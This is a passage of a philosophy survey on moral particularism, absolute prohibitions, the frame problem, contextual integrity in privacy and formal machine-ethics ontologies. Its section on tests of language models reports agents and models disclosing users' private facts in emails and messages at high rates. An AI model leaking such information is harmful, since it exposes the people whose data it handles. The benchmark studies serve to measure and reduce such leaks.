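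McKeever and Ridge also have a positive argument for principles. A wise person can judge reliably in a wide range of new situations, which they think is possible only if a finite number of considerations affect one another in regular ways. Critics reply that people often gain knowledge of other subjects without principles, and that even wise people may fail when a situation is completely new. A driver who copes with any road in England may still be helpless on ice, so handling new cases well doesn't require a rule for every possible case.

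Selim Berker raises a different problem, about how reasons combine. Particularists tend to deny that any finite formula, such as adding up weights, determines the verdict from the reasons in a case. But without such a formula, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of something. A judge who learned that the call would protect a passenger might not know whether this made the call more likely to be right. If particularists accept a formula to avoid this problem, Berker argues, they are committed to many exceptionless principles.

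The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions another motive for particularism, which is that philosophers have searched for moral principles throughout history without widely agreeing on any. This is some evidence that the principles don't exist, but it is weak because philosophers don't widely agree on particularism either.

### Learning and prediction

Children learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to actions they have never seen. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think particularists can't explain this. If wrong actions had nothing in common apart from being wrong, a child who had seen fifty of them would have no way to recognise the next one. They conclude that there must be a pattern in the non-moral features of wrong actions, and that a statement of this pattern would be a kind of principle.

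Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024) describes how a judgement can change as such features come to light. We learn that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. When we learn that she did it to save a life, we decide she was right. When we then learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first opinion. A particularist can accept this description. The disagreement is about whether the changes follow a pattern that covers other cases.

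In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from examples, but denies that only a believer in principles can explain the similarities between those examples. Elsewhere he compares moral concepts with the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although Dancy thinks these uses share no core meaning. He thinks experience with a concept such as cruelty likewise teaches someone the different kinds of difference it can make.

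This shows that a concept can be learned even if its uses have no single element in common. But a good dictionary can list the main uses of "and", and a similar list for "cruel" would give Jackson, Pettit and Smith much of what they want. A particularist could say that we recognise the pattern without being able to state it, as we recognise a face, but this would concede that there is a pattern. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) gives a limited defence of the bolder view that the actions a moral concept applies to have no natural feature in common.

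Brad Hooker objects that particularism would make it harder for people to cooperate. People can cooperate only if they can predict what others will do, and it is harder to rely on someone who decides afresh each time whether a promise matters. Dancy replies that we can generally rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without giving them principles of rationality. Chappell compares Gerry, who follows principles, with Patty, who weighs the reasons in each case. Both are predictable if they judge well, but Chappell thinks it is easier to work out what Gerry's principles require than what Patty will conclude, since any fact that favors an action in one case might count against it in another.

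Gerry's advantage is smaller if his principles have many exceptions, because other people then have to guess how he will apply them. Hooker's objection also concerns which guides people should follow, not what makes actions right, so a holist could accept all of it and teach her children to keep their promises, as a utilitarian might.

### Ross's duties

W. D. Ross gives context a smaller role than Dancy does. His book *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude, being just and not harming others. Each of these always counts, though other duties can outweigh it. If breaking a promise is the only way to save Holland from flooding, you should break it, but the promise still counts against doing so. Ross thinks circumstances determine which duties apply and which matters most, but he doesn't think circumstances can reduce a duty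 to nothing or make it count the other way.

Dancy tries to refute this with a strange example. Suppose you have promised not to keep your next three promises, and you then promise to post a letter. He suggests that the new promise may be no reason to post it, or even a reason not to. But it seems at least as natural to say, as Ross could, that posting the letter keeps one promise and breaks another, and that both count. Forced promises are harder for Ross, who would have to say that they count for a little or that they aren't really promises.

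Dancy also asks how Ross could learn from one case that a feature counts in every case. The usual answer is that a feature is relevant if it would decide the matter were it the only relevant one. Dancy objects that any feature trivially passes this test. We can't improve the test by imagining an action with no other features, because no action could be kind and nothing else. He compares the attempt to judging a footballer's contribution by imagining the match without any other players.

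One can also hold that some reasons vary and others don't. Cullity and Holton (2018) discuss this view as weak particularism in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, and note that its defenders can't support it with a holism about all reasons. The view fits the examples well. The fact that a joke is funny can easily change from a reason for telling it to a reason against. It is much harder to think of a case in which killing an innocent person doesn't count against an action at all. Dancy allows that such invariant reasons may exist, but thinks they would be invariant because of their particular content, not because reasons have to be. Chappell replies that if killing the innocent always counts against an action, this is either an astonishing fluke or a moral principle.

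### Absolute prohibitions

An absolute prohibition leaves less room for context than Ross's view does, because it settles the verdict rather than only counting towards it. Immanuel Kant thought that lying was always wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) defends the idea that some acts, such as choosing to kill the innocent, are forbidden whatever the consequences. Chappell gives "But that would be murder—end of story" as an example of how people express such rules.

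Absolutists don't have to think that all of morality works this way. Chappell notes that Anscombe denied that principles settle every ethical question. Anscombe could therefore agree with Dancy about jokes and borrowed books.

Dancy's main objection to absolute principles is that they can't conflict. If all actions of one type are wrong under one principle, all actions of a second type are right under another, and an action belongs to both types, we have to give up one of the principles. But in real life there are often serious reasons on both sides. This is a good objection to a morality made up entirely of absolute principles, but it is less effective against a short list of prohibitions, because one can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing.

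### A murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Kant considers a man whose friend is hiding in his house when a murderer comes to the door and asks whether the friend is there. Kant says the man may not lie, even to save his friend. If the man says his friend has gone out, and the friend has in fact slipped away and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thinks we can hold the liar responsible for the death. This is a poor argument, since telling the truth is far more likely to get the friend killed. Kant's position depends on his belief that we owe truthfulness to everyone, whatever harm it causes.

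Most people think the man should lie, but philosophers explain why in different ways. Ross can say that lying counts against the action but saving his friend counts much more strongly in its favor. Dancy can say that the murderer's purpose is a defeater, so nothing about the lie is wrong. Margaret Little and Mark Lance treat "lying is wrong" as true in normal conditions, and a murderer at the door makes the conditions abnormal. Ross and Dancy would give different advice if silence would protect the friend equally well. On Ross's view the man should keep quiet, because there is still a reason not to lie, while on Dancy's he could do either.

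Anscombe's list of forbidden things in the 1958 essay includes treachery but not lying. By treachery she meant winning someone's trust in a grave matter and then betraying him to his enemies. If the man promised to hide his friend, telling the murderer where the friend is would be treachery. Someone who absolutely forbids both lying and treachery would have to tell the man to shut the door or to say something true but useless, such as that he saw his friend at the market that morning. If the murderer would see through either response, the absolutist has to accept that the friend may die.

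Even for Kant, whether the man is lying depends partly on the setting and on what the man believes. An actor who says "he isn't here" on stage is not lying, and neither is the man if he believes that his friend has left. If he thinks his friend is in the cellar, he is lying, even if the friend has climbed out of the window and the statement is true.

It is less clear whether the murderer's intentions can do the same. Kant was replying to Benjamin Constant, who held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. If we build this into the definition of a lie, deceiving a murderer isn't lying, and an absolutist can allow it. Students' notes from Kant's earlier lectures contain a similar idea about a robber who demands to know where someone's money is. In the 1797 essay, however, Kant defined a lie simply as an intentionally untrue statement to another person, so the murderer's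 intentions made no difference.

Changing the definition risks writing every excuse into it. If "lying" meant telling a falsehood when one ought not to, the rule against lying would have no exceptions, but it would be useless to the man at the door. An absolutist needs a definition that people can apply without first knowing whether the action is wrong.

Anscombe complained that Kant never considered whether a lie might be better described as a lie told in particular circumstances than simply as a lie. She thought that circumstances could change whether taking someone's property was unjust. For example, if you need to blow up a man's machine to divert a flood, his claim to it may lapse, and taking it would then not be theft in the morally relevant sense. But if a judge punishes someone he knows to be innocent, she thought that no further circumstances could make this just unless they changed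 what he was doing. Discovering that the judge actually believed the man guilty would change this, but the punishment would still be unjust if he knew the man was innocent and punished him to prevent a riot.

Whether absolutism conflicts with fullness therefore depends on how we describe the action. For Kant, whether it is wrong to say "he isn't here" depends on whether the speaker is on stage, whether someone is hiding in the cellar, and what the speaker believes. But if we describe the action as lying, Kant's answer is that it is wrong, even when the listener is a murderer with an axe.

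## Whether all of the context can be used, or should be

A judge deciding whether the man at the door lied has to know what he believed about the cellar. On the procedural reading of the claim about context, she would also have to look up every other feature of the case. Someone who must act within minutes can't do this. Even a judge with unlimited time would sometimes judge better without certain facts.

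### Facts that a fair judge should lack

Many universities hide students' names from the people who mark their exams. Floridi allows for such practices and adds that being informed can even be morally wrong or dangerous.

It is easy to justify hiding a student's name from an examiner, because who wrote an essay has no bearing on how good it is, but it is harder to justify hiding a relevant fact. Suppose a student's father died the week before the exam. The university should consider this when deciding what to do about her result, but one examiner who knew about the death might add ten marks out of pity and another might add none. The university can avoid this inconsistency by having the examiner mark the essay without knowing about the death, and letting a committee that sees all such cases decide what allowance to make.

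Criminal courts sometimes go further and keep a relevant fact from everyone who decides the verdict. A man accused of burglary is somewhat more likely to be guilty if he has two earlier burglary convictions, but English and American judges can keep such convictions from a jury if they would prejudice it more than help it. Suppose the other evidence supports a 60% probability of guilt and the convictions should raise this to 65%. Jurors who never hear about the convictions will give an estimate 5 percentage points too low. If hearing about them would raise the jurors' estimate to 95%, it would be 30 points too high. This jury is more accurate without the fact, although a perfect reasoner would be more accurate with it.

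Finding out a fact can also wrong somebody. The hospital committee reviewing the neurologist's call could read the driver's whole medical file, including notes about his marriage. But doing so would intrude further on the man whose privacy is at issue, so the committee needs a better reason than the slight chance that something in the file bears on her conduct.

A fact can bear on the correct verdict even if a particular judge would go wrong by using it, so these examples count against showing judges the full context but not against the view that the correct verdict depends on it. Hiding facts also requires somebody to decide in advance which ones to hide, and that person can make mistakes. A university that hides students' names will sometimes miss a case in which the examiner knows the student and would have noticed that someone else wrote the essay.

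Floridi's example of useful ignorance is John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for the basic institutions of their society if they didn't know their own place in it. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their class, their talents, their idea of a good life or which generation they belong to, so they can't choose principles to suit themselves.

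Rawls designed the same device for institutions, but one can also try it on a smaller question. Suppose a town has to choose a rule about when doctors may tell employers that someone has epilepsy. A driver with epilepsy might want complete secrecy, while a daily passenger might want the driver's employer to know everything. Someone who could turn out to be either has a reason to take both interests seriously. She might let doctors report that a patient must not drive, without naming the illness.

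Rawls thought that the veil should become thinner in stages, so it doesn't support judging actions without knowing much about them. People choose principles of justice first, then a constitution, and then laws, and they know more at each stage. When judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases, they have access to all the facts. The town can therefore choose its rule without knowing who will gain from it, but the committee still needs to know whether the neurologist's patient drives a bus.

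### Knowing more than one can act on

People also avoid facts because knowing them is painful. Floridi discusses this in his 2006 paper on the tragedy of the good will. The paper makes six assumptions about the Good Will, a caring person who wants true and relevant information but has limited means of getting it. Her responsibility tends to grow with what she knows. She always does what she judges best, so weakness of will can't explain her failures.

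Floridi calls a situation tragic when such a person's information and power don't match. Oedipus had a king's power but didn't know who his parents were. Cassandra foresaw the destruction of Troy, but Apollo had made sure nobody would believe her. Lucretius describes a man who is content to watch a shipwreck from the shore because he is safe himself. He isn't a tragic figure, because he has no wish to help.

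According to Floridi, information technology puts individuals in Cassandra's position, because every day it brings them news of famines, wars and diseases that they can do little about. His main example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about a quarter of a million people. Sixteen months earlier, *The Economist* had described ways of detecting tsunamis, but nobody had set up a warning system there. People all over the world then watched the suffering almost as it happened.

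Floridi doesn't think someone in this position can get out of it by no longer following the news, or by following only the news that suits her, though she may be tempted to try. He thinks a free press should stop people from choosing not to know, and he mentions the many Germans who learned nothing precise about Nazi crimes because they asked no questions.

He suggests four remedies instead:

- Well-meaning people can gain more power to help.
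- They can get better information, including feedback on whether their efforts work.
- They can act through larger agents, such as states, charities and international organisations.
- Humanity as a whole can take responsibility for how it designs the world.

The third remedy seems the most useful, because several governments together could have built a warning system that no single reader of *The Economist* could have built. The evidence for the first remedy is weaker. Floridi cites World Bank figures in which the share of people in developing countries living on less than a dollar a day fell from 40% in 1981 to 21% in 2001. Much of that fall came from economic growth in China, so it is weak evidence of the power of well-meaning people elsewhere.

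The most doubtful assumption is that responsibility grows with information. Floridi himself accepts that nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. (He supports this with the logical rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted, but someone can be permitted to do something she is unable to do.) So if the Good Will learns of a disaster she can do nothing about, she may grieve, but she has no duty to prevent it.

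The case is different if she can help a little. Suppose she can spare £500 a year and knows of ten charities that would each use it well. Learning about an eleventh doesn't increase the amount she ought to give, though it may change which charity should get the money. Further information is worth her time only if it might improve that choice enough.

Floridi ends with the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which eight economists met in 2004 to rank ways of spending an extra $50 billion on developing countries. They ranked measures against HIV/AIDS first and rated all three proposals on climate change "bad" because they expected the costs to exceed the benefits. Floridi approves of the method even if one disagrees with these conclusions. A donor who relies on such a ranking doesn't have to study dozens of projects herself, but she has to trust how the panel compares them, including how much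 weight it gives to people who will be alive in a hundred years.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

The Good Will at least knows about the evils she can't prevent, but nobody knows most of the effects an action will have over the centuries. James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) uses this ignorance as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. In his example, a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

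Lenman's argument is roughly this:

1. Killing or saving someone affects which people will exist in later generations. So do many trivial acts, since delaying a couple by a minute can change which child they conceive.
2. Those people's lives have effects of their own, which may continue for as long as there are people.
3. Nobody can foresee more than a tiny part of all this.
4. So if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, nobody can tell which acts are right.

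A consequentialist can accept the conclusion and deny that it is an objection, because an act can be right without anybody knowing it. This is the fact-relative view of "ought" again, and it doesn't help the bandit decide what to do.

The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose sparing the woman is worth 1, and the hidden effects of sparing her rather than killing her are either +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. The total is either 1,001 or −999, so sparing her has an even chance of turning out better. But the expected value of sparing her is ½ × 1,001 + ½ × (−999) = 1, so the evidence still favours it.

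Lenman doubts that we are entitled to the equal probabilities. If we treat possibilities as equally likely whenever we know nothing to distinguish them, we get different answers depending on how we divide them up. Dividing the bandit's hidden effects into +1,000, −1,000 and −2,000 and treating these as equally likely would give an average of about −667, which would imply that he should kill her. Lenman also thinks the visible reason would be absurdly weak compared with everything hidden. He compares it to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all you know is that one of them will lead to a dog breaking its leg.

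The comparison isn't very damaging. If the planners had no other reason to prefer either plan, they should spare the dog. The dog would seem a trivial basis for the decision because so much else was at stake, but nothing they knew about the rest would favour either plan.

Hilary Greaves's "Cluelessness" (2016) answers the point about probabilities. In cases like the bandit's, for every story in which sparing the woman leads to a tyrant, there is an equally plausible story in which killing her does. This symmetry in the evidence justifies treating the two stories as equally likely, without relying on a general principle about how to divide up possibilities. Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Giving people mosquito nets saves lives, but it may also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't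 symmetrical, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Greaves seems right about both cases. The bandit can ignore the next two thousand years because he has no information about them that favours either option. A charity that distributes nets has some information of this kind, so it can't ignore population growth on the same grounds, however difficult the subject is. But if the consequences themselves are part of the context, a procedure that uses the full context would require both to consult them, which neither can do.

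### Telling what is relevant

Even if procedure only requires a judge to consult every *relevant* fact, she still has to find out which facts are relevant, and she can't do this by checking them all. If it takes one second to see that a fact doesn't matter, ruling out 10,000 facts takes nearly three hours, which is far too long to help the woman in anaphylactic shock.

This difficulty resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a computer to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. In their example, a man looks up a number in the telephone book so that he can call it. Before the program can infer that he is able to make the call, a programmer has to add a statement that he still has a telephone after looking up the number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that could change, the programmer might have to write 100,000 such statements,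 nearly all of them to specify that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

Logicians have since found ways around this. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed how to write one statement for each fact, listing everything that can change that fact. The program can then infer that the fact otherwise stays the same. This reduces the 100,000 statements to about 1,000. But even with fewer statements, a program may still have to work out which of their many consequences matter for its task.

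Philosophers often call this wider difficulty the frame problem too. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The first model pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The next model is designed to work out the side effects of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third model can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it never attempts the rescue because it spends all its time identifying thousands of irrelevant effects to ignore.

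People rarely work this way. A nurse proceeds as usual, without stopping to rule out the curtains as irrelevant, until something looks odd, such as cloudy liquid in a vial that should be clear. This takes little time, but it depends on her having the right expectations. If she didn't know the liquid should be clear, she wouldn't notice the problem.

McCarthy later suggested a way to represent such background assumptions. In "Notes on Formalizing Context" (1993), he writes *ist*(*c*, *p*) to mean that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. For example, let *p* be "the driver is fit". In the context of a running club, this might mean that he can run ten kilometres, and in the context of a licensing office, it means that he is safe to drive, so *p* can be true in the first context and false in the second. A program needs further rules, which McCarthy calls lifting rules, to infer what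 is true in one context from what is true in another. One such rule might be that someone who had a seizure last week is unfit in the licensing office's context, even if he is fit in the running club's.

McCarthy thought that some contexts are "rich", meaning that a program can have facts about them but never a complete description. He also thought there is no outermost context, because one can always step outside a context and state assumptions that people inside it took for granted. McCarthy was writing about logic for computers, not about ethics or Floridi's theory. But if the neurologist's situation is a rich context in his sense, no judge could look up everything in it, however much time she had.

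### Judging a flow by five parameters

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum takes the opposite approach to procedure. Her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, starts with a short list of things to check. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains, privacy is not secrecy but the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of the social context in which it takes place, such as health care, education or friendship. To compare a flow with these norms, one has to specify five parameters:

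- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as with consent, in confidence or for sale.

Nissenbaum's account of social contexts builds on theorists such as Pierre Bourdieu and Michael Walzer rather than on information ethics, but she shares Floridi's interest in what happens when a message passes from one party to another.

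Suppose the bus driver's family doctor sends the neurologist a history of his seizures, in confidence. This is appropriate by ordinary medical norms. The table changes one parameter at a time and keeps the other four the same.

| Parameter changed | New value | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The family doctor sends the neurologist the driver's seizure history in confidence | Appropriate |
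| Subject | The history belongs to the driver's sister, who isn't the neurologist's patient | Inappropriate |
| Sender | A priest who heard about the seizures in confession | Inappropriate |
| Recipient | The manager of the bus company | Inappropriate |
| Type of information | Notes about the driver's marriage | Inappropriate |
| Transmission principle | The doctor sells the history | Inappropriate |

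The table shows that it isn't enough to ask whether information is sensitive, because the seizure history is equally sensitive whether it goes to the neurologist or the manager. Nor is it enough to ask whether the driver agreed. Nissenbaum objects to treating the subject's control as the only test of privacy, and she allows that public health can justify passing on information against a patient's wishes.

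The neurologist's call to the company breaks the norm of medical confidentiality, but on Nissenbaum's view this verdict is only provisional. She then evaluates both the norm and the practice that breaks it by considering the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context. Health care exists partly to cure people and stop disease. If patients fear that their doctors will break confidentiality, they may lie to them, switch doctors or stay away, endangering other people's health as well as their own. This counts against the call even if the company would treat the driver kindly, but the danger to forty passengers counts in its favour.

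The five parameters therefore limit only the first step. The evaluation that follows has no fixed list of facts and can extend to patients the neurologist will never meet. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) complain that studies of how people use technology often identify which flows are appropriate but rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

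Nissenbaum also gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between different interests. She acknowledges the objection that norms may survive because they suit powerful people. If a town's doctors had always reported their patients' illnesses to employers, someone who checked the neurologist's call against the five parameters would find nothing wrong with it, and could criticise the custom only in the later evaluation.

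### A logic of privacy norms

The first step is definite enough to write in a formal language. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, did this for some aspects of the theory, with Nissenbaum as one of the authors. Their logic has positive norms, which allow a transmission if some condition holds, and negative norms, which forbid it unless some condition holds. A message is allowed if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

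allowed = (*P*₁ or *P*₂ or … or *P*ⱼ) and *N*₁ and *N*₂ and … and *N*ₖ.

Suppose a clinic has one positive norm, that it may send patients their own records, and one negative norm, that it may give a patient his psychotherapy notes only if his psychiatrist has already approved this. The negative norm comes from the American health privacy law HIPAA, as Nissenbaum quotes it. The clinic may send a patient his blood test results, because this satisfies the positive norm and the negative norm doesn't apply. It may not send him his psychotherapy notes without approval, because this breaks the negative norm even though it satisfies the positive one. It also may not send his blood test results to a newspaper, because this satisfies no positive norm.

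The psychiatrist has to approve before the clinic sends the notes, so the logic has to represent time. Barth and colleagues use temporal logic, which can express conditions about what has happened and what must happen later, such as a duty to notify the patient within a month. They report that their model can express many of the privacy ideas in HIPAA and in American laws on children's data and on banking. They also show that standard methods for temporal logic can answer several important questions about compliance with the norms.

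The program still depends on people for its norms and facts. If nobody has recorded the psychiatrist's approval, the program can calculate correctly and still forbid a transmission that is allowed. It also can't show that the law is good. As *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out, laws don't always reflect a society's moral norms, and asking individual users what they prefer may miss the collective side of privacy.

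### Tests of language models

A language model that writes emails for someone has to judge many flows of information that nobody has written norms for. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this when they remember a lot about the user. It used 10 invented people, with an average of 147 facts each about topics such as health, money and relationships. For each person, the models wrote messages in about 45 situations, such as applying for a bank loan, where some facts were necessary to share and others were inappropriate.

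GPT-5 wrongly revealed 25.1% of the facts that it should sometimes have withheld, and it shared only 56.6% of what it needed to. GPT-4o wrongly revealed the least, at 14.8%, but it also shared less of the necessary information than any other model. Qwen-3 32B wrongly revealed 69.1%.

These figures are worst-case rates. The model wrote each message five times, and a fact counts as revealed if the model gave it away even once in any unsuitable situation. A model with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a fact in each message would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of leaking it at least once in 200 messages. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, its rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty. The high rates are still worrying, because nobody can take back a fact once a message has revealed it.

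The labels may also have favoured GPT-5, one of the models tested, because the researchers used it to decide which facts were appropriate to share. They had it answer as people with three different attitudes to privacy and kept only the labels on which all three agreed, which leaves out most borderline cases.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 AI agents that can use a person's calendar, messages and to-do lists. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of 117 scenarios. In runs where the agent attempted the task, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both usually included the information the task required, but Claude leaked inappropriate information in 14.0% of them and Gemini in 98.3%. The researchers warn against reading these rates as estimates for ordinary use, because they had searched for scenarios that made other models leak.

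Some of the labels are debatable too. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague a status update with what remained. Claude sent all twelve items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. The test counts this as a leak, and most users would probably be annoyed, but the instruction can be read that way.

Goel and Gurevych told three of the models to name the recipient, and the norms appropriate to that recipient, before writing anything. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the share of outputs containing everything necessary rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. They also had a separate model remove private details from finished messages without being given the task. This reduced leaks too, but the share of messages containing everything necessary dropped from 63.3% to 22.5%. It is hard to tell which details a message needs without knowing why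 someone is sending it.

Mireshghallah and colleagues had less success with instructions. When they told models to be careful about privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing. This may be because a general warning doesn't direct a model to consider the recipient, although the two tests also used different models and tasks. Training also seems to help. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model revealed about 26% of facts after 48 tasks on the *CIMemories* test, while its specially trained version stayed below 5%.

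### Whether five parameters are enough

Some of Nissenbaum's colleagues think she needs a sixth parameter. Anupam Datta, who worked on the formal logic, has urged her to add how the recipient will use the information. A hospital might send the driver's records to a laboratory that uses them first to check his medication and later to advertise drugs. The five parameters of the original flow are the same in both cases, unless the transmission principle already limits what the laboratory may do. Nissenbaum says she finds this proposal increasingly persuasive, partly because a company can get data by buying another company instead of asking for the data.

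Information may also concern several people. If a genetic test shows that the driver has an inherited form of epilepsy, it also reveals something about his sister, who may not have agreed to share the result even if he has. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests language models on such cases, which earlier tests hadn't separated from cases with a single subject. Some data also have no obvious type when someone collects them, such as Nissenbaum's examples of mouse clicks and signals from motion detectors. She thinks such data escape privacy norms entirely because they seem to have no meaning, although a company may later work out something personal from them.

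Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, suggest that three parameters matter most: the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. They found directions for these parameters in the internal activity of language models and used them to make the models more discreet. When they added directions for the subject and the sender, their measure of privacy protection fell from 98.8% to 62.4%. This shows which parameters were useful for controlling four small models, but it doesn't show which ones matter morally. The priest who repeats a confession does wrong because of who he is and how he learned what he knows, even if a doctor could properly send the same history to the same neurologist.

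The five parameters, like a level of abstraction, can fail to distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts. The neurologist's call may be justified if her patient drives a bus, but probably not if he works alone at a desk. Yet in both cases the subject is a patient, the sender is his doctor, the recipient is his employer, the information is a diagnosis, and the patient hasn't consented.

Nissenbaum could answer that the values are too coarse, and that the subject in the first case is "a patient who drives a bus". This separates the two calls, but patients who drive buses may differ in other ways, such as whether one of them resigned this morning. Each difference could go into the description of the subject or the transmission principle. There would still be five parameters, but no limit to how much information they contained.

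Somebody also has to find out the value of each factor. *ContextLens* (2026) used language models to assess cases under European privacy law and the EU's AI Act. Nearly all the cases had more than five relevant factors that the models couldn't determine from the description. A doctor can use a form with five boxes to see what to ask about, but she may still have to send the message with some of the boxes empty.

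## Describing a moral situation to a machine

Five fields can describe one flow of information, but a program that judges many kinds of action needs a description of the whole situation, and people have to decide beforehand what to include. Designers have done this in different ways, mostly without reference to information ethics, though one audit takes its headings directly from Floridi.

### Auditing nudges for children

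A nudge changes what people do by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. For example, countries that register people as organ donors unless they opt out have more registered donors than countries where people must opt in. Software can now find nudges by itself. A video game might learn to show a thirteen-year-old girl a friend's score just as she is about to stop, because this keeps her playing, even though no designer planned it.

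*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023) presents a set of questions for independent auditors of games and social media. Ganapini and Panai complain that AI audits usually follow the stages in which a company builds a system, and so overlook the situation in which the system does good or harm. They organise their own audit around Floridi's seven components, sorted into four groups.

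| Group | Floridi's components | A question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The agent's shell, factual information, envelope, infosphere | How do you balance children's interests against those of shareholders? |
| Agent | Agent | How many agents can act at the same time? |
| Receiver | Patient | Can the child understand the message? |
| Information process | Action | Does the system invent nudges for each child as it goes along? |

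The agent is the software that produces the nudges, which in a game is usually several programs acting together. The patient is called the "receiver", because people outside ethics tend to misunderstand the word "patient". As in Floridi's work, almost anything can be a receiver, so one question is whether the company has identified things other than people that its product affects, such as democracy or the level of literacy.

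In Floridi's 2002 model, only the agent has a shell. Ganapini and Panai improve on this by giving the receiver one too. If software steers a girl towards influencers who promote a stereotype of femininity, the effect depends on whether she recognises it as a stereotype or thinks she has to live up to it.

Each question comes with the kind of evidence that would answer it, such as a contract, an internal manual or a physical test of the product. The company supplies most of the facts, and the auditor checks them. Some facts are awkward to collect, because finding out whether a child is disabled or has trouble with the language requires more personal data, yet the same audit asks whether profiling is off by default. Ganapini and Panai recognise this conflict and want an ethics committee to supervise it.

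They don't use Floridi's laws about entropy. They say they rely on no particular ethical theory and aim to keep the situation morally neutral. But neutrality depends on values, since a game that keeps a child awake until midnight departs from it only if her sleep matters. In practice, their values come from documents such as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They set no pass mark and acknowledge that the framework still needs practical testing.

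It is hard to find another system whose designers give information ethics as their reason for modelling context. Writers on machine ethics more often cite Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper about what counts as a moral agent. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) sets out their three conditions for agency. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, mentions their proposal to redefine moral agents but avoids the dispute by calling any machine that contains an ethical theory an "ethical machine". Neither paper uses Floridi's model of the situation around the agent.

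### ApplE's two modules

ApplE describes context in much more formal terms, and its designers don't cite Floridi. Aijaz, Mutharaju and colleagues first presented the project in January 2024 in a two-page conference paper, *An Ontology to Capture Contextual Information to Facilitate Ethical Decision-making*. Later that year, in *Bridging Ethics and AI*, Aijaz (2024) described the ontology as the first of three steps towards moral machines. The next two are a large collection of cases and a program that reasons from them. Aijaz and colleagues released the first version of the full paper in February 2025 and have since revised it.

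An ethicist drew up the main classes, and engineers wrote them in a logical language. One module covers theory and contains branches of ethics, theories such as consequentialism and virtue ethics, principles such as nonmaleficence (not doing harm), and the typical issues of fields such as medicine and business. The other describes the event's time and place, the agents with their roles and intentions, the actions, and the severity, usefulness and duration of each consequence.

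Axioms connect the classes. Four of them, in words, are:

- Every context describes some event.
- Every action affects some passive agent.
- For every ethical principle, there is some action that violates it.
- Every morally right action upholds at least one ethical principle.

The second axiom differs from Floridi's view. In ApplE an agent, active or passive, is something that can both do and receive actions, such as a person, an animal or a company. When the technician wipes the only copy of the rainfall readings, Floridi can treat the readings as the patient, but in ApplE they can't be one. A program reasoning from the axiom would infer that the action affects some unnamed agent, rather than report an error.

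Aijaz and colleagues explain the third axiom as meaning only that an action *may* violate a principle. The axiom as written is stronger, because it rules out a principle that everyone has always obeyed. This is unlikely to cause trouble in practice, but it shows how easily a formal statement can be stronger than intended.

### Thirty tablets of OxyContin

The main test case comes from the American opioid epidemic. A doctor prescribes thirty tablets of OxyContin, a powerful opioid, to a teenager in pain after dental surgery. The doctor means well and wants to save the patient repeat visits, but doesn't fully know how addictive the drug is and breaks a policy by prescribing so much. The patient becomes addicted.

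To describe this case in ApplE, a user enters the doctor as the active agent, the patient as the passive agent and the prescription as the action. The consequences are pain relief, which is good, mild and brief, and addiction, which is bad, significant and lasting. The doctor's intention is good. The prescription upholds beneficence (doing good) but violates nonmaleficence and responsibility.

A rule then turns these entries into a label. Each has a score, and the rule calculates

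total = severity × utility × duration + intention + violated principle + upheld principle.

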